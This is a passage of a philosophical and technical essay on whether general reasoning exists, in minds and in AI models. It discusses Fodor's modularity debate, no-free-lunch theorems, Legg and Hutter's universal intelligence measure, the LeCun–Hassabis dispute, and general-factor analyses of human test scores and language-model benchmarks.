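Samuels replies that a system can have access to everything without looking at everything. A reader who can borrow any book in a large library doesn't read them all before answering a question. Brooke-Wilson (2023), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a computation to be manageable. Search engines suggest that it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient because an encapsulated system can still face an enormous task. For example,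 a route planner that has only the distances between sixty towns would never finish if it tried every possible order of visiting them.

If Samuels and Brooke-Wilson are right, the argument from computation fails, and Fodor loses one reason for his pessimism. But his question about relevance remains, because a general system would still have to select which information to consult.

### Whether the two sides still disagree

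Defenders of massive modularity have also changed what "module" means. A Fodorian module cannot draw on any outside information while it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carruthers's 2006 book requires only that a module cannot draw on all of it. A system that consults nine-tenths of a person's beliefs would meet this condition. Carruthers drops speed and shallow outputs from the definition, and eventually domain specificity. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban go further and count any mechanism with a specialised function as a module.

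Beaulac (2014), in *Back to the Fodor-modules*, complains that such a broad term tells us very little. He compares it to calling both oxygen and arsenic "non-metals" and refusing to distinguish them further. He also quotes a 2007 paper by Elsa Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby, which calls Fodor's concept "neither useful nor important for evolutionary psychologists".

The dispute is therefore partly about how a word is used. Fodor denied that central systems are encapsulated in his strict sense, and Carruthers does not claim that they are, so both could be right.

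Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) think that most of the dispute over modules is confused because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, the two sides describe the mind at different levels. Evolutionary psychologists describe mechanisms and what they are for, as a physiologist describes the heart as a pump. At that level a module is a part with a function, and it would be odd if the mind had parts without one. Fodor and his allies instead describe an agent with beliefs and goals, and ask which parts of the mind operate outside the agent's influence. The Müller-Lyer illusion is striking only at this second level, because the viewer knows the lines are equal and still sees them as unequal.

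Egeland (2024) replies that this misdescribes both sides. Most defenders of massive modularity think that modules are specialised for particular subjects as well as particular functions, and some of their opponents care more about subject matter than about encapsulation. Egeland still considers it a real question how much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms.

Egeland seems to be right about this. If every reasoning mechanism in the mind dealt with only one subject, such as physical objects, other people or living things, Fodor's picture of a general central system would be wrong however we defined "module". A strictly domain-specific version of massive modularity would be wrong if even one mechanism reasoned about all these subjects.

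### Routing and combining information

Fodor thought that a wholly modular mind could not work, because something has to send each piece of information to the right module. A mechanism that sorts information about every subject must deal with every subject, so at least one part of the mind would be general. The "big switch" that Feigenbaum and colleagues discussed for computer programs has the same weakness.

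Barrett replies that no sorter is needed. Perceptual systems could post their results in a shared workspace, where each module would respond only to information that fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. Carruthers, following Sperber, similarly suggests that the most noticeable or relevant information might win the competition for attention without an executive to select it.

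Wilson adds that Fodor's argument shows at most that some parts of the mind are less modular than others. If each module needed a less modular one to supply its input, the least modular systems would be the perceptual ones at the start of the chain, yet these are Fodor's own best examples of modules. Wilson also points out that one specialised system can supply many others, so information need not pass through a general sorter first.

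These replies work best for information that is easy to classify. A module for faces could respond to anything with two eyes above a mouth, but a module for detecting cheats would have to respond to broken promises, unreturned favours and forged invoices, which do not look alike. Recognising each as cheating may already take some reasoning about promises, friendship and accounting. Barrett's shared workspace removes the need for a central sorter, but each module still has to recognise which information it should process.

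A modular mind would also have to combine information from different modules, since everyday plans involve people, places and objects at once. Carruthers proposes that language does this. Suppose one module represents a toy as being in a corner with a long wall on its left, and another represents the toy as being near a red wall. The language system can put both into one sentence, such as "The toy is by the red wall, in the corner that has a long wall on its left." When people say such a sentence silently to themselves, their language system processes it as if they had heard it, and the modules can then use the combined information. Repeating this cycle would produce a train of conscious thought about any mixture of subjects.

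Carruthers calls his view "moderately" massive modularity because he accepts that conscious thought is domain-general, but he denies that it needs a separate general mechanism. If he is right, general reasoning is a real capacity that results from language and specialised systems working together, much as Descartes thought judgment came from the will and the intellect.

However, the proposal explains only how two sentences are joined, not how people choose which two to join or work out what follows from them. Carruthers also acknowledges that people can entertain suppositions that no module would produce, such as that someone has moved the object, and can then judge how plausible they are. He thinks small additions to the modular design might explain these abilities. But Fodor thought a modular system could not judge how plausible a supposition is in the light of one's other beliefs, so most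 of the explanation may have to come from the additions.

### Language models and Fodor's pessimism

Language models bear on this dispute because their developers do not write rules about which facts matter in which situation. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the usual design, the transformer, relies on a process called attention. Attention repeatedly updates the model's representation of each token with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that are more relevant. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class". If a prompt mentions both the confederate's story and the public holiday, a model can likewise connect them, although nobody wrote a rule about banks and holidays. A language model is therefore not encapsulated, in Fodor's sense, with respect to the text it is processing.

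*The Frame Problem* describes Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars's proposal for how the brain might determine what is relevant. Many specialised processes would judge relevance in parallel, and a shared "global workspace" would combine their contributions. Transformers also run many attention processes in parallel, although this resemblance does not show that they work like brains. If either system does solve the problem this way, no single part of it decides what is relevant. A mind could then have the open access that Fodor described without a separate general reasoner.

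*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) cites Fodor's view that the frame problem is a deep barrier to general cognition, and restates the problem as a written prompt to test how language models deal with it. A good answer would be evidence against the view that no computer can pick out what is relevant. But whoever writes a prompt has already selected a few facts from all those that might have mattered. It would be more impressive if a model given only the confederate's story suggested checking for a public holiday, because it would have to find that possibility among everything it had learned in training.

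Fully automating general reasoning would answer only part of Fodor's pessimism, by showing that a computer can do the open-ended thinking he found mysterious. But his "First Law" is about how well people understand such thinking, and developers can train a network to pick out relevant facts without knowing how it does so. To overturn the law, researchers would also have to explain how the network picks out those facts.

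## Mathematical arguments about whether any reasoner can be general

Fodor and his opponents argued about how the human mind works, but some mathematical results apply to every possible learner, human or artificial. Some AI researchers think these results rule out general intelligence. Whether the results do so depends mostly on how much weight each possible problem gets.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

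Suppose a forager knows whether red berries and black berries are edible and has to guess about white ones. Each color may be edible or not, which gives eight possible cases. The table below applies two rules to all eight. If red and black berries are both edible or both inedible, the forager guesses that white ones are the same under the "alike" rule and different under the "unlike" rule. If red and black berries differ, the forager guesses under both rules that white ones are edible.

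| Red edible? | Black edible? | White edible? | Guess by the "alike" rule | Guess by the "unlike" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | yes (right) |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | yes (right) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
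| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Both rules are right four times out of eight, and so is any other rule. The rows form pairs that differ only in the white berries. The forager has the same evidence in both rows of a pair and so makes the same guess, which is right in one row and wrong in the other.

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. Every learning method does exactly as well as random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible answers for the unseen cases. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that a general-purpose method therefore has the same average performance as a specialised one. The general-purpose method does moderately well in every kind of situation, while the specialised one does very well in a few and badly in the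 rest.

The average counts all eight rows as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. It means that nothing the forager learns about red and black berries can change the odds for white ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) quotes an earlier analysis that calls this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". All methods are therefore equally bad in such a universe. Wolpert himself denied that they are equal in practice. He explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the real world.

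Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker conclusion, which needs no assumption about how likely each situation is. Any method that works from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds. For example, if only the white berries are poisonous, the "alike" rule fails and the "unlike" rule gets them right. So no learner is best in every possible world, but a learner could still be good at many things in our world if that world is orderly enough.

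### Why one learner can still do well in many subjects

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world data have order. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a piece of data. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Among all possible strings of zeros and ones, at most about one in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. Yet the researchers could greatly compress most of the real data sets they tried.

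They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in subjects far from those they were designed for. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks built for image recognition. The networks still found patterns that held for new cases. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, and so did untrained language models.

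These experiments are good evidence that a single learner can suit many subjects because the subjects share a kind of simplicity. But they tested classifying things and continuing sequences, which are very different from planning a journey or choosing a research question.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out another way for a method to be general. Many standard methods need two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions about what kinds of pattern to consider. Such a method can work on any subject, much as modus ponens does, but somebody has to choose suitable assumptions for each subject. A person who chooses them does part of the reasoning. Goldblum and colleagues show that a program can do some of this work by trying many models and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. The program still chooses from candidates that a person listed, so an automated researcher would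 have to do more.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

If counting all possible worlds equally makes learning hopeless, an obvious alternative is to count simple worlds for more. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for simplicity would let one method succeed in "all interesting problem domains". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already built a definition of intelligence on the same idea in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the score of an agent is:

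Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
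- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits, on some chosen computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test included the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number would be 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

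The measure rewards breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Like Google DeepMind's list of faculties, the formula concerns only what an agent achieves, not how it works inside.

### The reference machine and the missing calculation

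Programs have different lengths on different computers. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem because switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But each extra bit halves a weight, so ten extra bits could divide it by about a thousand.

The invented example below has two games. A specialist earns 0 in game A and the maximum reward of 1 in game B. A generalist earns 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B.

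| Reference machine | Weight of game A | Weight of game B | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes A in 2 bits and B in 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Describes A in 5 bits and B in 2 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. They choose a machine on which one environment has a very short program. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured strategy, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A similar construction can give the ideal agent for one machine a score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that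 the score is "entirely subjective", a notable concession given that Hutter helped to invent it.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and sensible ones might give similar results for most real systems. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are sensible. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine, but noted that choosing the standard raises the same problem. This problem weakens the argument about real data much less, because the choice of machine makes a difference of at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when a data set is large.

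Once people agree on a machine, universal intelligence is an exactly defined target, but nobody could compute a system's score or whether it had reached a given one. Finding a short program for an environment proves that the environment's complexity is no higher than that program's length, but no general procedure can establish that a shorter one doesn't exist. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore tried to build a practical test that approximates the definition.

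### LeCun and Hassabis on "general intelligence"

These questions became the subject of a public argument in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he said, people play chess badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

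Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree because of the no free lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

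Hassabis and LeCun disagree partly about words. Both think that finite systems specialise, and neither thinks people are good at everything, but Hassabis is willing to call a somewhat specialised system "general" and LeCun is not. Their substantive disagreement is about how far human learning extends beyond the tasks evolution prepared people for, and about what to build.

LeCun and his colleagues develop his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that a learner with finite energy will do better by concentrating it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, which would leave almost none for each. They doubt that one AI system could both fold laundry and predict the shapes of proteins as well as two specialists could, unless it contained specialised parts.

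The energy argument works only if effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. But learning arithmetic, for example, helps a student with both accounting and navigation. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The theorem therefore cannot determine how much a generalist loses, which has to be measured.

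Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills, which resembles the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence. But speed of learning also depends on the choice of tasks. Averaged over all eight rows of the berry table, no forager learns faster than any other. They avoid this problem by counting only tasks with "utility", a term they deliberately leave undefined.

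### From computable in principle to learnable in practice

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A patient person with a pencil and endless paper could work through any program by hand, so Hassabis is right that people are roughly Turing machines. But this is a very low standard, which a 1980s home computer would also meet if it had unlimited memory. That computer could run the world's best chess program, very slowly, but it could not have come up with the program.

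Hassabis claims that a general system can learn anything computable, which is a stronger claim than that it can run anything computable. Leike and Hutter describe a mathematical result of this kind, in which an ideal predictor devised by Ray Solomonoff makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a program can generate. No computer can run this predictor exactly. A real learner could instead test every possible program against the data, but there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is only a dozen characters of text. Testing them all at a billion programs a second would take about 40 trillion years.

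There is a further difficulty with "enough data". If all eight rows are equally likely, the forager can't infer anything about white berries, however much time or memory is available. The only data that would help is the answer itself, which would make reasoning unnecessary.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the same general objection, that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's step from theory to practice fails, because what a finite learner achieves depends on which patterns it tries first, and being a Turing machine doesn't determine that. But their comparison doesn't show that people are specialised. Almost all the problems people can't handle are patternless, like a random list of edible and poisonous berries, and no learner could solve them from examples.

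Better evidence of specialisation would be problems with a pattern that machines can learn and people cannot. Chess does not quite qualify, because people do learn it. Their weakness against computers shows that their skill is limited, but limited skill is compatible with great breadth.

Hassabis's examples of chess and aircraft are more persuasive than his appeal to Turing machines, because real, finite learners invented them. But like Carruthers's point about science, they are evidence more about humanity as a whole than about any one mind. A list of human inventions also leaves out anything people have failed to think of.

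### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think AI researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions that people tend to treat as one. In the table, f(t) is a model's score from 0 to 1 on task t, and Q is the probability distribution from which tasks are drawn.

| Assumption | What an evaluator measures | In symbols |
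|---|---|---|
| Generality | The model's expected score on a task drawn from Q | E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q |
| Stability | Its scores on a fixed set of tasks S, combined by a fixed rule F | F(f(t) for every t in S) |
| Realism | Its expected score, on the assumption that a hidden trait I produces the score on each task through a function gₜ | E[gₜ(I)], with t drawn from Q |

Dhar and colleagues accept only generality, which is close to the breadth reading of "general reasoning". Realism is closer to the separate-system and common-factor readings, because on that view something inside the model explains its scores.

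The paper illustrates the difference with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it learns them all. The second focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence", which the paper says cannot capture the conflicting demands of the three games.

The example may only show that it helps to train for the test, since the successful engineer knew about polo in advance and the unsuccessful one did not. It is also easy to supply a hidden trait that fits all three sports. The definition allows I to be a list of any length, so it could be the robot's three scores. Realism is a substantial claim only if a few numbers account for scores on many tasks, which is an empirical question. The best-known candidate is the general factor in human test scores.

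Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, since a model that fails only trivial tasks may have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. They therefore add a measure of how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty, and treat tighter clustering as greater generality. This measure describes how predictable a model is, but gives little information about how much it can do. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about thirty times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10.

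A larger problem is how to choose Q. Universal intelligence is also an average over environments, with weights set by the reference machine, and changing those weights reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist. Changing Q can do the same. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at law will score higher than a more even one if most of the tasks are mathematical, and lower if most are legal. Dhar and colleagues ask only for "a diverse and representative sample of tasks", without specifying what the sample should represent.

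No choice of Q is neutral. If every possible problem gets the same weight, all learners score equally, and favouring simple problems again raises the question of whose notion of simplicity to use. The most practical choice is probably to draw tasks from what people actually ask AI systems to do. The score would then measure usefulness to present users, and it could change because the users had changed. Evaluators could freeze the mixture of tasks to keep scores comparable, but they would then be accepting part of the stability assumption. They could still draw new tasks from that mixture each time, which a fixed test does not allow.

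A developer who states Q specifies which tasks count, but a high average over Q doesn't show that a model's ability will transfer to tasks outside it. Predicting success on new kinds of task requires a reason to think they have something in common with the old ones, either in the tasks themselves or in the system that performs them.

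## Correlations between test scores in people and in AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most people to be good at arithmetic and at fitting shapes together. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single ability, general intelligence, that contributes to every test. Researchers have recently found a similar pattern in the benchmark scores of AI models. Both patterns support the common-factor reading of "general reasoning", but a separate reasoning system is only one of several possible causes.

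### The positive manifold and the general factor

Psychologists call the pattern in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 between two tests means people's scores on one exactly predict their scores on the other, while 0 means scores on one don't help predict scores on the other. Not every set of tasks shows the pattern clearly. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, fewer than half of the correlations between tasks reached 0.1, although the researchers had deliberately included some tasks they expected to have little to do with fluid intelligence.

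The general factor, *g*, summarises the correlations with one number per person. Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shapes, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this total as possible. In this example the weights are equal, and the calculation is:

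- Variance of the component: (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 3 = 2
- Share of the total variance: 2 / 3 = 67 per cent

The 3 × 1 comes from the tests themselves and the 6 × 0.5 from the three pairs, each counted twice.

These percentages are easy to misread. Three tests with no correlation would still give 33 per cent, and ten tests that all correlated at 0.5 would give 55 per cent. Factor analysis, a related method that tries to leave out what is peculiar to each test, would give 50 per cent for either three or ten tests that all correlated at 0.5. Percentages from studies with different tests and methods are therefore only roughly comparable. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance on human intelligence tests.

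The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that if all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, it follows mathematically that every test contributes positively to the leading factor (*g, a Statistical Myth*, 2007). Finding *g* in a set of scores therefore adds little to the finding that the scores correlate, and it doesn't explain why they do.

### Fluid reasoning and the CHC hierarchy

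The standard description of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, is a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow skills, such as rotating a shape in the mind, at the base. One broad ability is fluid reasoning (Gf), the ability to solve new problems where prior learning helps little. Another is crystallised ability (Gc), or acquired knowledge. A vocabulary test mostly measures Gc. A typical test of Gf is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out what belongs in the gap.

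Some definitions of AGI use models' scores on the CHC abilities. But Conway and colleagues argue that CHC theory describes which test scores correlate, not how people arrive at their answers, and so is not a psychological theory.

Fluid reasoning (Gf) is the part of the hierarchy closest to what most people mean by general reasoning. Anderson (2017) reports in *Binet's Error* that the psychologist Gustafsson compared several statistical models on data from 1,000 people and found that Gf and *g* were the same factor. If that is right, the common factor in mental tests is whatever people use to solve unfamiliar problems. A single reasoning system would explain this well, but a set of abilities that unfamiliar problems all require might do so too.

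### Several mechanisms, one set of correlations

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, argued from 1916 onwards that the correlations could arise without a general ability. In his sampling model, the mind contains a large pool of small independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share some bonds.

For example, suppose the pool has 100 elements and each test uses a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25. If a person's score is the sum of the elements the test uses, the expected correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number each test uses, or 25 / 50 = 0.5. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the general formula for the expected correlation as √(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of the pool that the two tests use. A test that used 90 per cent of the pool and one that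 used 40 per cent would correlate at 0.6.

Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. A single factor still accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, though the average over a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent. The scores also passed a standard check for having only one factor. Shalizi does not think the mind works like this, and acknowledges that the simulated *g* is too tidy, since real intelligence tests fail the same check.

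A different explanation, mutualism, is that skills help each other grow. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, borrow the idea from models of ecosystems in which species benefit one another. A child's vocabulary, for instance, makes it easier to follow explanations in mathematics, and those explanations teach the child new words. In the model, each skill has its own limit, which depends on genes and environment, and other skills can push it higher. Once growth has stopped, the first of three skills is at the level

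x₁ = K₁ + M × (x₂ + x₃)

where K₁ is the skill's own limit, x₂ and x₃ are the levels of the other two skills, and M is the strength of the help. The other skills follow the same rule. Suppose the three limits are unrelated and equally variable across people, and M is 0.2. Solving the equations shows that each skill then depends on its own limit with a weight of 4 and on each of the other limits with a weight of 1. The correlation between any two skills is (4 + 4 + 1) / (16 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

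| Explanation | Assumption about the three tests | Correlation between any two |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | One shared ability accounts for half the variance in each test | 0.5 |
| Sampling | Each test draws at random on half of a pool of independent elements | 0.5 on average |
| Mutualism | The skills have unrelated limits, and each adds a fifth of its level to the others | 0.5 |

The first principal component accounts for about 67 per cent of the variance in every row, so it can't show which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues report more generally that mutualism with equal interactions implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal weights. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, similarly conclude that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although the two models give very different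 accounts of how the brain works.

### Objections to sampling and mutualism

Tredoux thinks Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without, because any bond in his model can contribute to any test. That makes each bond a small piece of general ability, and the pool general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". The dispute is partly about words. People with stronger bonds on average would do better on most tests, and we could call that average their general ability. But it would be an aggregate, like a country's national income, with no single mechanism for damage or training to affect.

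Tredoux's other objection, which is more important for reasoning, is that hard problems usually have steps that depend on one another, so applying more mental elements at once doesn't solve them. A traveller planning a journey from Lisbon to Warsaw has to know when the first train arrives before choosing the second. Something has to divide the problem into parts, order them and combine the results, and Thomson's model has nothing that does this. The model may therefore explain why test scores correlate without explaining how anyone solves a problem.

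Psychologists have also raised empirical objections to sampling. According to van der Maas and colleagues, critics say that some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, though they would expect such tests to draw on few elements. The critics also say that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, though they would expect damage to a shared pool to affect many abilities at once. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that the evidence for these objections is robust.

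Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the grounds that *g* is already stable from the age of three. If skills became correlated by helping each other, he argues, they should be less correlated in young children. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong. Mutualism has some direct support. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites evidence that a growing vocabulary improves performance on matrix puzzles, and vice versa. Even weak and scattered interactions between skills can produce a positive manifold.

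### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a more detailed version of sampling theory, called process overlap theory. In it, each test item requires some processes specific to its subject, such as spatial or verbal ones, and some executive attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Tests in many different domains draw on these executive processes. But no single process is necessary for every item, so the theory does not include a general ability.

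The theory also treats executive attention as a bottleneck. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but not across domains. To solve a matrix puzzle, a person has to meet both its spatial and its executive demands. If someone has a 0.9 chance of meeting the spatial demands and a 0.5 chance of meeting the executive demands, their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Even perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 0.5. Weak executive attention will therefore lower scores on tests of many kinds, which makes the scores correlate. Conway and colleagues say this also explains why *g*, fluid reasoning and working memory capacity (the ability to hold information in mind and work with it) are so closely related.

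Kovacs and Conway acknowledge that their theory treats the executive system as "a black box", without specifying what its processes are or how they are related. Process overlap theory is still closer to Fodor's picture of the mind than Thomson's model is. Like Fodor's picture, it includes processes that work on any subject, and Fodor did not need a single mechanism to do all the thinking. If Kovacs and Conway are right, people reason with several domain-general processes, and *g* does not measure any one of them.

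### The case for a real *g*

According to Anderson, most experts on mental testing have come to accept that *g* is real. One reason is that *g* does not seem to depend on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues in which independently constructed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. Another reason is that *g* predicts a wide range of outcomes, including academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity.

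Very simple tasks provide some evidence about why people's scores on different tests correlate. In an inspection-time task, two lines appear for a fraction of a second, and the participant says which is longer. Anderson reports that the shortest exposure at which people can do this reliably correlates with IQ at about 0.5. Comparing two lines seems to have little in common with defining a word, so the correlation suggests that people differ in something basic, such as how fast they process information. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variance in IQ unexplained, and critics suspect that people who score well may be using better strategies.

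The other arguments for *g* don't rule out rival explanations. If two large sets of tests both drew widely on Thomson's pool, they would also give nearly the same factor, since each would be estimating the overall strength of the pool. A score can also predict outcomes without measuring a single cause. Shalizi remarks that a score combining IQ with physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, but nobody would think it measured one underlying trait.

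Van der Maas and colleagues make the same distinction with thermometers and economic indexes. Thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings, whereas an economic index summarises many measurements without causing any of them. *g* could be like the temperature or like the index. If it is like the temperature, something causes the correlations between test scores, but after a century of research psychologists have not agreed on what that cause would be. The human evidence therefore strongly supports a common factor but doesn't settle whether there is a separate system behind it.

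### One factor or several in AI models

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the first such study, published in 2023 by Ryan Burnell, Han Hao, Conway and José Hernández-Orallo. They analysed the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models. The comprehension factor correlated with the other two, at 0.43 and 0.51, so a general factor might lie above all three, as it does in CHC.

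David Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024. They removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. They tried to group the tests by CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. One general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. According to Krakauer, they interpreted this factor as achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallised ability, and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

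The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for evaluating AI, treats these conflicting results as a sign that such analyses are premature. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI. More recent work nevertheless favours one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance and was strongly related to every benchmark. They regard this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure the same thing aren't much more informative than one.

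Kearns thinks the general factor found in such studies is largely a proxy for model size, because larger models, trained on more data, do better on almost everything. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, along with measurement error, determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than an existing method did.

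Size can't be the whole explanation, because it accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. Models of equal size also differ in how much text their developers trained them on and how carefully the developers chose it. But Kearns's point doesn't depend on size alone, because size and training together could produce a common factor without a shared method of reasoning, as processor speed did in the example of the fifty computers.

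### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as models improve. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. (Krakauer reports that 42 per cent are present, but the counts in the paper's appendix give 45 per cent.) Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

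The main analysis used five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than is usual in human test scores. Krakauer then dropped GPQA Diamond and divided the models by release date.

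| Period | Models | Variance in the first component (four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

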